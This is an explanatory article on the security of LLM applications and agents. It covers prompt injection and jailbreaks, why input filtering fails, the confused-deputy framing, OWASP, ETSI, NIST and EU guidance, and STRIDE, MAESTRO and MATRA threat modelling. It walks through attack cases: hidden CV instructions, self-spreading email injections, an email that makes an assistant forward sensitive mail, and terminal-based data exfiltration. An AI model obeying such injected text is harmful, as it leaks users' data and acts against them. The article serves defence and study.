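# Security practice for AI applications: threat modelling, adversarial testing and whether anyone knows how to build secure AI systems

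## What an AI application is and why ordinary input checks do not protect it

An AI application is software that sends text to a large language model and uses the output. The model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text by continuing the text it receives. Examples of AI applications include chat assistants, document summarisers, customer-service bots and programs that write code. Some applications only display the model's output. Others let the model choose actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and carry them out through tools over several steps. Developers call these applications agents.

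Securing these applications means finding out how an attacker could misuse them, building them so that misuse is harder or does less damage, testing them, and monitoring them after release. Much of this practice comes from older software security, but the methods for separating commands from data transfer badly. Conventional software can keep the commands it executes apart from the data it handles, and when a program fails to do so, developers mostly know how to fix it. A language model takes in both as one stretch of text. Attackers exploit this by writing text that the model treats as an instruction, and some security practitioners conclude that nobody yet has a mature method for securing AI applications.

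### From a request to an action

A company might give its employees an AI assistant that can read their inboxes, search the company's files and send email from their accounts. An employee could then ask it to go through new messages and answer a supplier who wants to know a delivery date. The model cannot open an inbox by itself. Ordinary code, written by the developer, assembles the text that the model receives (the prompt) and carries out the actions that the model's output calls for.

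The prompt contains text from several authors. It begins with the developer's instructions and a description of the three tools, followed by the employee's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same arrangement in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex's prompt is a list of items, and each item in the initial list has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Software then converts the whole list into tokens, which are integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one.

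The model's output either answers the user or requests a tool call. In the second case the surrounding code runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, and this loop continues until the output contains no more tool calls. For the email assistant, the first output might request the inbox, the second a search for the delivery schedule, and the third an email to the supplier. By then the prompt holds text by the developer, the employee, the colleagues who wrote the files and everyone who sent a message that morning. Bolin notes that each new prompt opens with the whole of the previous one, so an email that the code fetched at the first step is still there when the model produces the last. (Long conversations are an exception, because the software eventually replaces them with a condensed version.)

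Much of this is untrusted content, meaning any text or image the model reads that an attacker could have created. Anyone who knows the employee's email address can send text to the inbox. The company's files are safer, though they also include documents from suppliers and job applicants.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to the model makes it act against the intent of the developer or user. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022. In *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* (Willison, 2022), he traced it to the step where a program joins the developer's instructions to input from somebody else.

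In direct prompt injection, the person using the application types the attacking text. An employee might try to override the company's instruction that the email assistant search only their own department's files. In indirect prompt injection, the text sits inside untrusted content, and the attacker never uses the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could process the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on that page, invisible to the user, changed what the assistant did. The paper also anticipated attacks on a personal assistant that reads email, has access to personal data and sends email. An attacker would only have to email the user, and because the assistant can send email, the injection could copy itself from one inbox to the next,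 as a computer worm does.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its developer's rules, typically to get content it would otherwise refuse to produce. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which Willison (2024) complained about. His test for prompt injection, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is whether the application joins trusted and untrusted text. Somebody who talks to a bare model can jailbreak it but cannot perform prompt injection, because no application is joining their text to trusted text. The terms overlap when the injection is direct, since an employee who overrides the company's instructions is also a user breaking the developer's rules.

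In the indirect case, the attacker is someone other than the user, and the user is the victim. Developers who rely on a model's training to refuse dangerous requests may therefore leave users unprotected. A model that never gives out a recipe for a poison could still forward a contract to a stranger, because forwarding a contract is an ordinary request for an email assistant and only the identity of the person asking makes it an attack.

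### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that security specialists have known for nearly 30 years. SQL is the language in which programs send queries and commands to a database. Suppose the company's file search runs on such a database and looks up documents by their owner. A developer can write the lookup in two ways:

```
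unsafe:  query("SELECT title FROM files WHERE owner = '" + name + "'")
safe:    query("SELECT title FROM files WHERE owner = ?", name)
```

The unsafe version inserts the user's input into a command and sends the database engine a single string, all of which the engine parses as SQL. If the supposed name contains SQL syntax, that syntax becomes part of the command, and the database runs a command the developer didn't write. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes a password-reset form with this flaw, where an attacker could change the administrator's password by submitting a crafted reset code.

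The safe version is a parameterised query. The program passes the command and the name as separate arguments, with a question mark in the command where the name would go. Only the developer's text determines the command's structure, and the engine treats the name as a value to compare. If an attacker types SQL into the search box, the engine searches for an owner with that text as a name and finds no match.

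The email assistant goes through the unsafe steps. Its code joins the developer's instructions, the employee's request and a message from outside, then hands the model one sequence of tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. The model computes, for every token in its vocabulary,

P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ),

the software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A sentence from an outsider's email enters this calculation in the same way as a sentence from the developer. The function takes no second argument that could hold the data, and has no equivalent of the question mark. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, makes this the centre of the contrast: inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where an applicant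 hides a line of text telling the model to approve the application. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the kind that SQL injection has. This is an argument from how current models work, and he words it as a likelihood rather than a proof.

Roles do not fully solve this problem, because a role reaches the model only as extra tokens marking a piece of text. Vendors train their models to give weight to these markers, but no mechanism outside the model enforces them. In 2022 Willison wanted model vendors to offer an interface with separate parameters for instructions and input, and most vendors have since built something similar, including the ranked roles in Codex. But in 2024 he added a note that system prompts, which hold the developer's instructions, had not proved fully reliable.

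Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much models rely on these role markers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a classifier on the model's internal activations, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. When they applied it to text written like a user's message but marked as tool output, it mostly identified the text as the user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% in the group with the least measured confusion to 70% in the group with the most.

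A correlation like this could have other causes, so a further experiment by Ye and colleagues is useful. They reworded attacks that imitated the style of a trusted role, keeping the argument but removing the style. The success rate fell from 61% to 10% across six OpenAI models from 2025. Newer models may follow the markers more closely, but that would still be a learned tendency, whereas the separation in a parameterised query holds for every input.

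### Why checking the input falls short

Developers usually inspect the input and reject or clean whatever looks dangerous, which was the weaker option even against SQL injection. In a 2024 alert on SQL injection, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warned that cleaning the input is brittle and that attackers can often get around it, as Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI release secure by design alert* reported. SQL at least has a fixed grammar, so a programmer can list the characters that end a value and begin a command. English has no such characters, and David C points out that an attacker can rephrase a blocked sentence in endless ways. The attacker can also encode the text, place it in an image, or use a short injection that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, all of which Greshake and colleagues considered in 2023.

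Filters also block legitimate messages. Willison recalls web forums in the 2000s that removed anything resembling an HTML tag, which made them useless for discussing HTML. Similarly, an email assistant with a prompt injection filter could lose the security team's messages about prompt injection. A harder problem is that legitimate email is full of instructions. A colleague might ask for the signed copy by Friday, and the employee may well want the assistant to act on that request. Whether an instruction is an attack depends on whether the employee would approve of it, and the text of the email does not contain that information.

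Many developers have proposed using a second language model as the checker, but an attacker can inject instructions into that model too by including a passage addressed to it. Willison's broader objection is that an attacker who keeps trying can beat even a filter that stops 99% of attacks. If each of 100 attempts has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and real attackers do better because they learn from their failures. Willison accepts that partial protection is enough for some applications, such as those where a malicious user would only get a strange answer in private. It is not enough for the email assistant, which can send company documents to anyone.

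### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem rather than a form of code injection. In this view, the model is a confused deputy, a privileged component that someone without its privileges induces to use them on their behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy*, a story that the systems architect Norm Hardy published in 1988 about a compiler on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let each customer name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the company's billing records.

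Hardy could not find a faulty line in the compiler. He concluded that the problem was that it had authority from two sources, the customer and the system's owner, and could not specify which it was using for a particular write. His solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. Customers could then give the compiler only files they already had the right to change.

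The email assistant is in the compiler's position because it acts with the employee's access to the inbox, files and outgoing mail while reading text from people who lack that access. When the model's output calls for sending a document to an outside address, the code that runs the tool receives a well-formed request from a component with permission to make it. Hardy could repair his compiler because every write had one traceable purpose, either the statistics or the customer's debugging output. A model computes a tool request from the entire prompt, and nothing in the request reliably records which sentence caused it. This is what David C means by "inherently confusable". A developer can make the confusion rarer and limit what the assistant can do, but cannot remove the confusion as Hardy did. David C adds that language models may therefore be unsuitable for some systems.

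### What a mature security method offers

SQL injection did enormous damage before developers brought it under control. According to David C, it first appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few were protected. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults. He fears generative AI is on the same path.

Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, argued in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) that neither teaching developers the remedy nor hunting for bugs afterwards had brought such flaws down to an acceptable level. A large program contains hundreds of places where a single mistake can create a vulnerability, and even experts make mistakes. So Google changed the interface to its databases. In the design described in *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), the query function accepts a special type of string instead of ordinary text. Code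 can build this string from fragments that the developer wrote into the program, but not from anything that arrives while the program runs. The unsafe lookup shown earlier would fail to compile. Some applications need to run arbitrary queries, and a security engineer approves these exceptions by hand. According to Google, one engineer working on it part-time is enough for hundreds to thousands of developers.

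Kern says that the hundreds of applications using this interface have had no reported SQL injection flaw in more than ten years. This record comes from the company that built the system and includes only reported flaws, but it covers many applications over a long period.

David C's remark that websites now rarely have the flaw seems too generous for software as a whole. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranked SQL injection second, up from third the year before, and CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* followed the exploitation of such a flaw in a file-transfer product, which affected thousands of organisations. These flaws persist because developers fail to apply the remedy, but the remedy still works. As Willison observed, a developer who finds a SQL injection flaw knows what to change and can be certain that the change will work.

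This history gives a standard for judging security practice in AI applications. A mature security method meets three criteria:

1. Its analysis is repeatable, so that two competent people who apply it to the same application find the same weak points. For SQL injection, an analyst traces every string that reaches the database back to its origin. In Google's design the compiler does this each time a developer builds the program.

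2. Its fixes close a whole class of flaw. A parameterised query stops attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it does not depend on recognising them. The closure has limits: Kern concedes that a determined programmer could still smuggle outside text past Google's string type, which protects against mistakes and not against sabotage.

3. Its tests predict results in use. Kern cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A clean test therefore says little about inputs that nobody tried, unless there is some reason to extend the result to them. For SQL injection the type check supplies that reason, since it constrains how the program builds its queries whatever the input, and ten years without a reported flaw agree with what it predicted.

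## What published guidance tells developers to do

Volunteer projects, government agencies and standards bodies have published advice on securing AI applications, most of it since 2024. This advice includes risk lists, which rank what tends to go wrong, and attack catalogues, which describe what attackers do. It also includes process requirements, which set out the steps an organisation should take while building and running software, and control sets, which list individual safeguards that an auditor can check for.

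### Risk lists and attack catalogues

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known for its lists of the worst flaws in web software. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications is a similar list for software built on large language models (LLMs). The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first and *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* sixth. Other entries include improper output handling, where an application passes the model's output to other software without checking it enough, and unbounded consumption, where excessive queries run up the operator's bill or let an attacker copy the model.

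OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its top 10 list for LLM applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure keep the top two places and excessive agency rises from sixth to third. OWASP uses "excessive agency" for applications that have more tools, permissions or autonomy than they should, so a bad output from the model can do damage.

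For the new ranking, the project team collected 7,714 incidents from public databases and could classify 6,639 of them, according to Cyber Security News. It gave this incident data about a quarter of the weight and a vote of practitioners the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to block injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the counts cannot confirm it, because they would be low whether the attack was rare or well defended against. Prompt injection's first place therefore rests on expert judgement. The ranking of excessive agency has firmer support. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells agent security, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that the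 experts and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk.

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) launched a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its entries include hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. At the launch, OWASP also pointed to the documents on agents it had published since February, including a catalogue of threats, a threat-modelling guide and development guidelines. It noted that NVIDIA's framework for agents relies heavily on the threat-modelling guide.

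Attack catalogues describe attacks without ranking them. MITRE, the non-profit that also ranks software weaknesses, maintains ATLAS, a continually updated collection of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. Recent additions appear to include publishing a poisoned tool for agents to pick up and breaking out of an agent's environment onto the host machine, according to *AI Security Standards in Q1 2026* (2026), an unsigned overview. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in final form in March 2025, sorts attacks and mitigations into a taxonomy to give people in machine learning and security a shared vocabulary. That vocabulary has been slow to spread, and the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), held the following January, still listed the lack of a common taxonomy among the themes of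 its sessions with practitioners.

A catalogue is mainly useful to a developer as a source of attacks to consider in a threat model, which is a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, how, and what stops them. Developers cannot tell from a catalogue when they have considered enough attacks.

### Requirements from design to retirement

NIST and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, have both published process requirements. NIST's SP 800-218A, from 2024, extends its general framework for secure software development to generative AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* describes SP 800-218A as identifying the parts of a model that are critical for security and good practices for securing them. It is therefore most useful to organisations that train or adapt models, since a company that builds an email assistant around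 a rented model controls fewer of those parts.

ETSI's requirements cover an AI system's whole life cycle. The first version, TS 104 223, appeared in April 2025 with 13 principles and 72 trackable items, by the count in Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI adopted its successor, EN 304 223, as a full European Standard in December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It also assigns duties by role, so a company that writes its own email assistant and runs it for its staff has the duties of both developer and system operator.

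At the design stage, the company must document the business need, the security risks and its plans for reducing them. It must also analyse threats, and its threat model should cover attacks specific to AI, "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". Data poisoning corrupts training data, and the other two extract information about it. ETSI names indirect prompt injection in the standard's introduction but not in this clause, so a developer who worked only from these examples would miss the attack that matters most to an email assistant. A more useful design requirement for the email assistant is that developers must manage the risk from functions the application does not need. ETSI's example is a model that handles several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. If the email assistant works only with text, switching off image input removes one way to deliver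 hidden instructions.

ETSI also requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". If David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, no application that reads untrusted content could be sure of meeting this requirement, taken literally. ETSI acknowledges in a later clause that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls an organisation applies. Security specialists call this residual risk. When developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell the operator, who must tell the users.

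At the building stage, organisations do more familiar work. They keep an inventory of their assets and how they connect, separate the development environment from the live one, and check their supply chain. If they use a poorly documented model or component, they must justify the choice in writing and add controls to reduce the risk. ETSI recommends logging every change to the system prompt, which makes sense because editing the prompt can change what the application does as much as editing its code. OWASP advises that if an agent has to write its output to a file, the developer should build a tool that only writes that file, instead of giving the agent a command line that can run anything.

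ETSI's principle on testing calls for "appropriate testing and evaluation". One of its supply-chain provisions is more specific and requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, so they can't simply accept the supplier's results. OWASP recommends automated code scanners as part of its advice on excessive agency. These scanners can find an unsafe database query, but they are little help with an email assistant that, like Hardy's compiler, has no faulty line of code. NIST has begun to fill this gap. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published initial experiments on testing agents for indirect prompt injection in January 2025, and a year later was still developing draft guidelines on evaluation.

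Before release, an organisation following ETSI's guidance should publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, test its plans for handling and recovering from incidents, and tell users which uses it prohibits. Any warning about unresolved threats should include the possible impact and what users can do about it.

Once the system is running, operators should keep monitoring it, and they must tell users before updating the model. Updates matter for security because test results from the old model may not hold for the new one. OWASP also recommends logging what the agent's tools do and limiting how often they can do it, but it distinguishes these measures from prevention. A cap on outgoing messages would not stop an injected instruction from sending the first message, but it would give someone a chance to notice before many more were sent.

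ETSI's last principle requires organisations to dispose of data and models properly at the end of a system's life. Parts of an application can reach that point before the whole does. OWASP describes a plugin that developers tried out and replaced but never removed, so the agent could still call it. A company retiring an email assistant would also need to revoke the assistant's credentials for the inboxes, which would otherwise keep working.

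An auditor can check many of these items, such as whether the inventory and the incident plan exist. It is much harder to check whether they make a successful attack less likely. Industry and regulatory frameworks list risks without evaluating specific defences, according to *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of language models delivered as a service. A developer who follows all of the guidance still has to find out elsewhere which filter, training method or architecture works.

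### NIST's control overlays

NIST could supply some of the missing detail through SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. Many organisations already use the catalogue, and US federal agencies have to. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology by selecting the relevant controls, modifying them, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to review an account's privileges. An overlay for agents could therefore turn a general principle into a requirement that an auditor could verify.

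No such overlay exists yet. NIST released a concept paper on 14 August 2025 that proposed five use cases: assistants built on large language models, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and controls for AI developers. On 8 January 2026 it published an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, such as those that assess credit applications. The outline was meant for discussion before a first public draft.

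NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems on 20 October 2026, because an executive order of 29 September had directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The five use cases stayed the same. On 2 December 2026, more than 15 months after the concept paper, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the outline for predictive AI, with no draft or final overlay for language models or agents. NIST had also asked the public in January 2026 how to secure agents, to inform future voluntary guidelines.

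### OWASP's maturity framework for agents

While NIST was working on controls, OWASP developed the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model to assess whether an organisation is ready for the agents it already runs. OWASP published the model on 3 June 2026 in a report on the state of agent security, which has since reached version 2.01. "Maturity" here means how well an organisation governs its agents, not whether the underlying security methods meet the three criteria for a mature method.

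Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) sets out the framework's two scales in full. One sorts deployments into six types, from AI tools staff use without approval (AT0) to agents the organisation built itself (AT5). The other rates governance from 0, where there are no policies and hardly any logs, to 3, where staff can watch the agents in real time and pause them, and software enforces the organisation's rules. A chart of the two scales marks in red the combinations where an organisation has deployed agents without adequate governance. An organisation in a red cell can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agents' permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough.

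Ariel Fogel, one of the report's leaders, said that most organisations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them. The framework lets these organisations see the mismatch quickly, and a team with no budget can use its second remedy. Its weak point is the rating. Saleme, in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, objects that it does not record who validated the level an organisation claims. A company that rates its own governance at 3 looks the same on the chart as one whose 3 an outsider has checked.

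### Restricting permissions in three documents

ETSI's standard, OWASP's entry on excessive agency and the maturity framework all tell developers to restrict what an agent can access. This follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task needs. This restriction limits what an attacker can do through a confused deputy such as the email assistant.

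ETSI requires that an AI system's permissions on other systems or data sources are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". The email assistant needs permission to read the inbox, search the company's files and send replies, so the company could grant all three, write a risk assessment and reasonably claim to comply. ETSI lets the operator decide how much risk is acceptable and choose controls based on its own risk tolerance and their cost. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same assistant complies.

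OWASP's entry is far more specific, and one of its examples is close to this case. An assistant has access to a mailbox to summarise incoming messages, but the plugin its developer chose can also send messages. An attacker's email then makes the assistant search the mailbox for sensitive information and forward it. OWASP offers three ways to prevent this: using a tool that can only read mail, logging in to the mail service with read-only access, or having the user review every draft and press "send". Anyone can check the first two by looking at the list of tools and the scope of the login. These two are deterministic controls, which ordinary code enforces outside the model with the same result whatever the model outputs.

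Those two remedies suit an assistant that only summarises. The company's assistant has to answer suppliers, so the remaining remedy is human approval. OWASP recommends approval for "high-impact" actions without giving a threshold, and the right threshold is not obvious. A reply confirming a delivery date looks harmless, but the same reply with the wrong attachment could expose a contract. The company could require approval for every message, as in OWASP's example, and an auditor could verify that requirement. Employees would then have to read each draft carefully enough to spot the problem, and permission settings can't guarantee that they will.

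The maturity framework tells the company to reduce permissions until its existing controls suffice, but its only test of whether they suffice is whether the governance level matches the deployment type. Deployment type is a poor basis for this test because it depends largely on who built the agent and whether it runs code. The email assistant would be an AT5 deployment if the company wrote it, but probably AT1 or AT2 if the company bought one with the same access from a vendor. An injected email could do the same damage in either case.

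All three documents recommend cutting the agent's access instead of trusting the model to use it well. A developer can tell whether an agent has access it does not need, but none of the documents provides a way to tell whether the access it does need is safe. A prompt injection against this assistant would use that necessary access. OWASP has since moved towards enforcement. In September 2026 it announced the donation of the Agent Control Standard, a specification intended to extend its guidance to controls that operate while an agent is running.

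### What binds developers

None of the OWASP, MITRE, NIST or ETSI documents is a law. NIST tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as apply to them. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards, but developers can ignore the standard unless a customer writes it into a contract.

A developer who follows ETSI's standard may still struggle to prove it. TS 104 216, the companion specification for assessing systems against the standard, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. That month ETSI (2026) released a separate method for continuous assessment, arguing that a one-off audit is no longer enough for systems that keep changing.

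The EU's AI Act places binding security requirements on some developers. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, security measures must address poisoned training data and inputs crafted to make the model err. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Software that filters job applications generally qualifies, so Article 15 would cover the CV-scoring system in David C's example. It usually wouldn't cover a general email assistant, even one with access to every document in the company.

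These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Developers will also need to know what "appropriate" means. EU law usually settles such questions through harmonised standards, and a company that follows one can presume that it meets the corresponding legal duty. In a guide written before the amendment passed, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, said the standards for the AI Act were still awaiting approval and offered non-binding recommendations in the meantime. EN 304 223 does not appear to fill the gap. Estonia adopted it at the end of 2025, and the national catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber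 Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link it to any EU directive or regulation.

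## Threat modelling an AI application

The usual method for the threat analysis that ETSI requires is older than language models. Analysts draw the system, look for ways to attack each part, rank what they find and choose controls. If they do this at the design stage, they can find flaws before anyone writes the code.

### Ordinary threat modelling with STRIDE

STRIDE is a widely used threat-modelling technique that Microsoft developed and applies to its own products. *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, describes its steps. Analysts begin with a data flow diagram made up of external entities (people and outside systems), processes (running software), data stores, and the data flows between them. They also write down their assumptions, such as whether an attacker could eavesdrop on the network.

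A simple diagram of the email assistant has 15 elements. The employee and outsiders are external entities, the assistant's code and the model are processes, and the mailbox and the company's files are data stores. The other nine elements are data flows. Outsiders send messages to the mailbox and supply some of the documents in the files. The code reads from both stores, receives the employee's requests and returns answers, sends prompts to the model and receives its output, and sends email to outsiders.

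Analysts then mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. An outsider's message crosses one when it reaches the mailbox. If the company rents its model from a vendor, each prompt crosses another.

The name STRIDE comes from six categories of threat:

- Spoofing: an attacker passes for a legitimate user or program, for instance by forging a supplier's address.
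- Tampering: an attacker changes data or software without permission.
- Repudiation: a user can deny having done something, such as sending an email, because no record proves it.
- Information disclosure: someone obtains information they should not see.
- Denial of service: an attacker makes a system unavailable to its users.
- Elevation of privilege: an attacker gains access that the system normally reserves for others.

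Analysts check external entities for spoofing and repudiation; data stores and data flows for tampering, disclosure and denial of service; and processes for all six types of threat. The email assistant's diagram therefore produces (2 × 2) + (2 × 3) + (9 × 3) + (2 × 6) = 49 combinations of element and threat type. For each combination, analysts go through a checklist of concrete threats and drop those that their assumptions rule out.

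Analysts rank the remaining threats, usually by likelihood and impact, and the ranking depends on the setting. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language-model systems, rates an attack that wastes a system's tokens as more severe in a scenario where the attacker needs no special privileges. Finally, analysts choose controls. Many threats to the email assistant have standard controls, such as checking the sender's mail server to catch forged addresses.

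### Where STRIDE strains

Ordinary software flaws matter in AI applications too. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) classifies 470 security advisories for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects to its user's messaging apps. Some are for parsing mistakes in the component that decides which commands the agent may run. Conventional analysis can find flaws of this kind, but prompt injection is much harder to handle with it.

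Analysts can't determine how a model will behave by reading code. They can check whether a mail server verifies passwords by looking at its code and settings, but they have no comparable way to check whether a model will follow an instruction in a supplier's email. The model might ignore the instruction 99 times and follow it the next. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), which adapts threat modelling to AI systems, argues that the conventional approach looks for deterministic flaws and doesn't carry over to a model's probabilistic failures. Analysts therefore can't drop a threat from the list by assuming that the model will behave as intended.

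The model also plays several roles. The diagram shows it as a process, but it acts as a user when it requests searches and emails with the employee's authority, and as a data channel when text from one message ends up in another. Analysts could classify an email containing injected instructions as spoofing (the outsider's words pass for the employee's), tampering (the words alter the prompt) or elevation of privilege (the words give the outsider the employee's access). Their choice determines which checklist they use next.

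Analysts can easily overlook a channel through which data can leave an application. In one of the six publicly documented prompt injection attacks that *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies, the model only output text to a terminal window on a Mac. The terminal treated part of that text as a control sequence and made a network request containing the stolen data. An analyst who assumed that the terminal only displayed text would not have expected data to leave through it.

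Finally, untrusted content can redirect the control flow, the order in which a program carries out its steps. In conventional software, the developer writes the possible paths in advance. The email assistant's model selects each step as it runs, so one email can lead it from the inbox to the file search to an outgoing message. These flows are all legitimate and appear on the diagram. The email crosses the trust boundary at the mailbox as intended, then joins the developer's instructions inside the prompt, where there is no boundary to mark. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, finds the same weakness in OpenClaw, where the model reads untrusted content in the same security domain as tools with full control of the system.

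*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tested Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which is based on STRIDE, on a practice banking application with 63 known vulnerabilities. The tool covered 35 of them, including every flaw in session management, but missed all ten in the application's AI customer support.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

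Several groups have adapted threat modelling to AI. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), a post for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), which divides a system into seven layers, each with its own list of threats.

| Layer | What it covers | A threat on Huang's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model itself | A hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour |
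| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and retrieval | Malicious data in the retrieval process |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | Theft of computing power |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Sensitive data leaking through logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers | Poisoned data in an AI security tool |
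| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, business applications and other agents | Manipulation of an agent into misusing its tools |

Analysts first divide their system into the layers and describe what its agents can do. They go through the threats listed for each layer, then look for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure (layer 4), plants data in the agent's data store (layer 2) and so corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1). Analysts then rate each threat's likelihood and impact, plan controls, and keep monitoring the system and updating the threat model.

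The layers help an analyst notice parts that a simple data flow diagram can leave out. The email assistant's diagram omits the logs, which may contain the text of every message the assistant has read. MAESTRO is less helpful with prompt injection. Huang names the attack in a separate list of agent designs, under conversational agents, and recommends input validation and safety filters, which an attacker can get around by rephrasing. Within the layers, an injected email could count as a compromised retrieval process (layer 2), an input validation attack (layer 3) or manipulation of the agent's goals (layer 7), so two analysts could place the same attack in different layers and choose different controls. Huang also leaves the rating scales to the analyst.

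### MATRA and the OpenClaw case study

*MATRA* (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment), by Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), starts from harm to the business and works back to the attacks that could cause it. The method has four stages.

1. System analysis. Analysts draw a data flow diagram with trust boundaries and use it to list the assets, such as databases, credentials and messaging accounts.

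2. Impact assessment. They select attackers who have a motive and a way in. For each asset, the system's owner then rates how badly the business would suffer if an attacker broke its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The grades are Low, Moderate and High. The result is a set of impact scenarios, such as customer records leaving the production database.

3. Attack trees. Each scenario becomes the root of a tree. Below it are the objectives that the attacker must achieve, then techniques for each objective (often from the OWASP and MITRE catalogues), and finally vectors, which are concrete instances of a technique in this particular system. Indirect prompt injection is a technique, and an injection through a customer support email is a vector.

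4. Risk quantification. Analysts give each vector two ratings: how well the attacker's skill matches what the vector requires, and how likely the vector is to succeed against the existing controls. A lookup table combines them. A Moderate match with a High chance of success gives a High likelihood, for example, while a Moderate match with a Low chance gives a Low one.

An attacker will choose the easiest vector for each objective but has to achieve every objective. The likelihood of the whole scenario is therefore

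L = minᵢ maxⱼ Lᵢⱼ,

where Lᵢⱼ is the likelihood of vector j for objective i. A second table combines L with the impact into a risk score from 1 (Very Low) to 9 (Very High).

Van hamme and colleagues applied the method to a hypothetical but realistic OpenClaw deployment. A lone developer runs an online booking platform, gives the agent instructions through Telegram and lets it answer customer support email. The agent can run commands and query the production database. They derived nine impact scenarios and rated eight of them as High impact.

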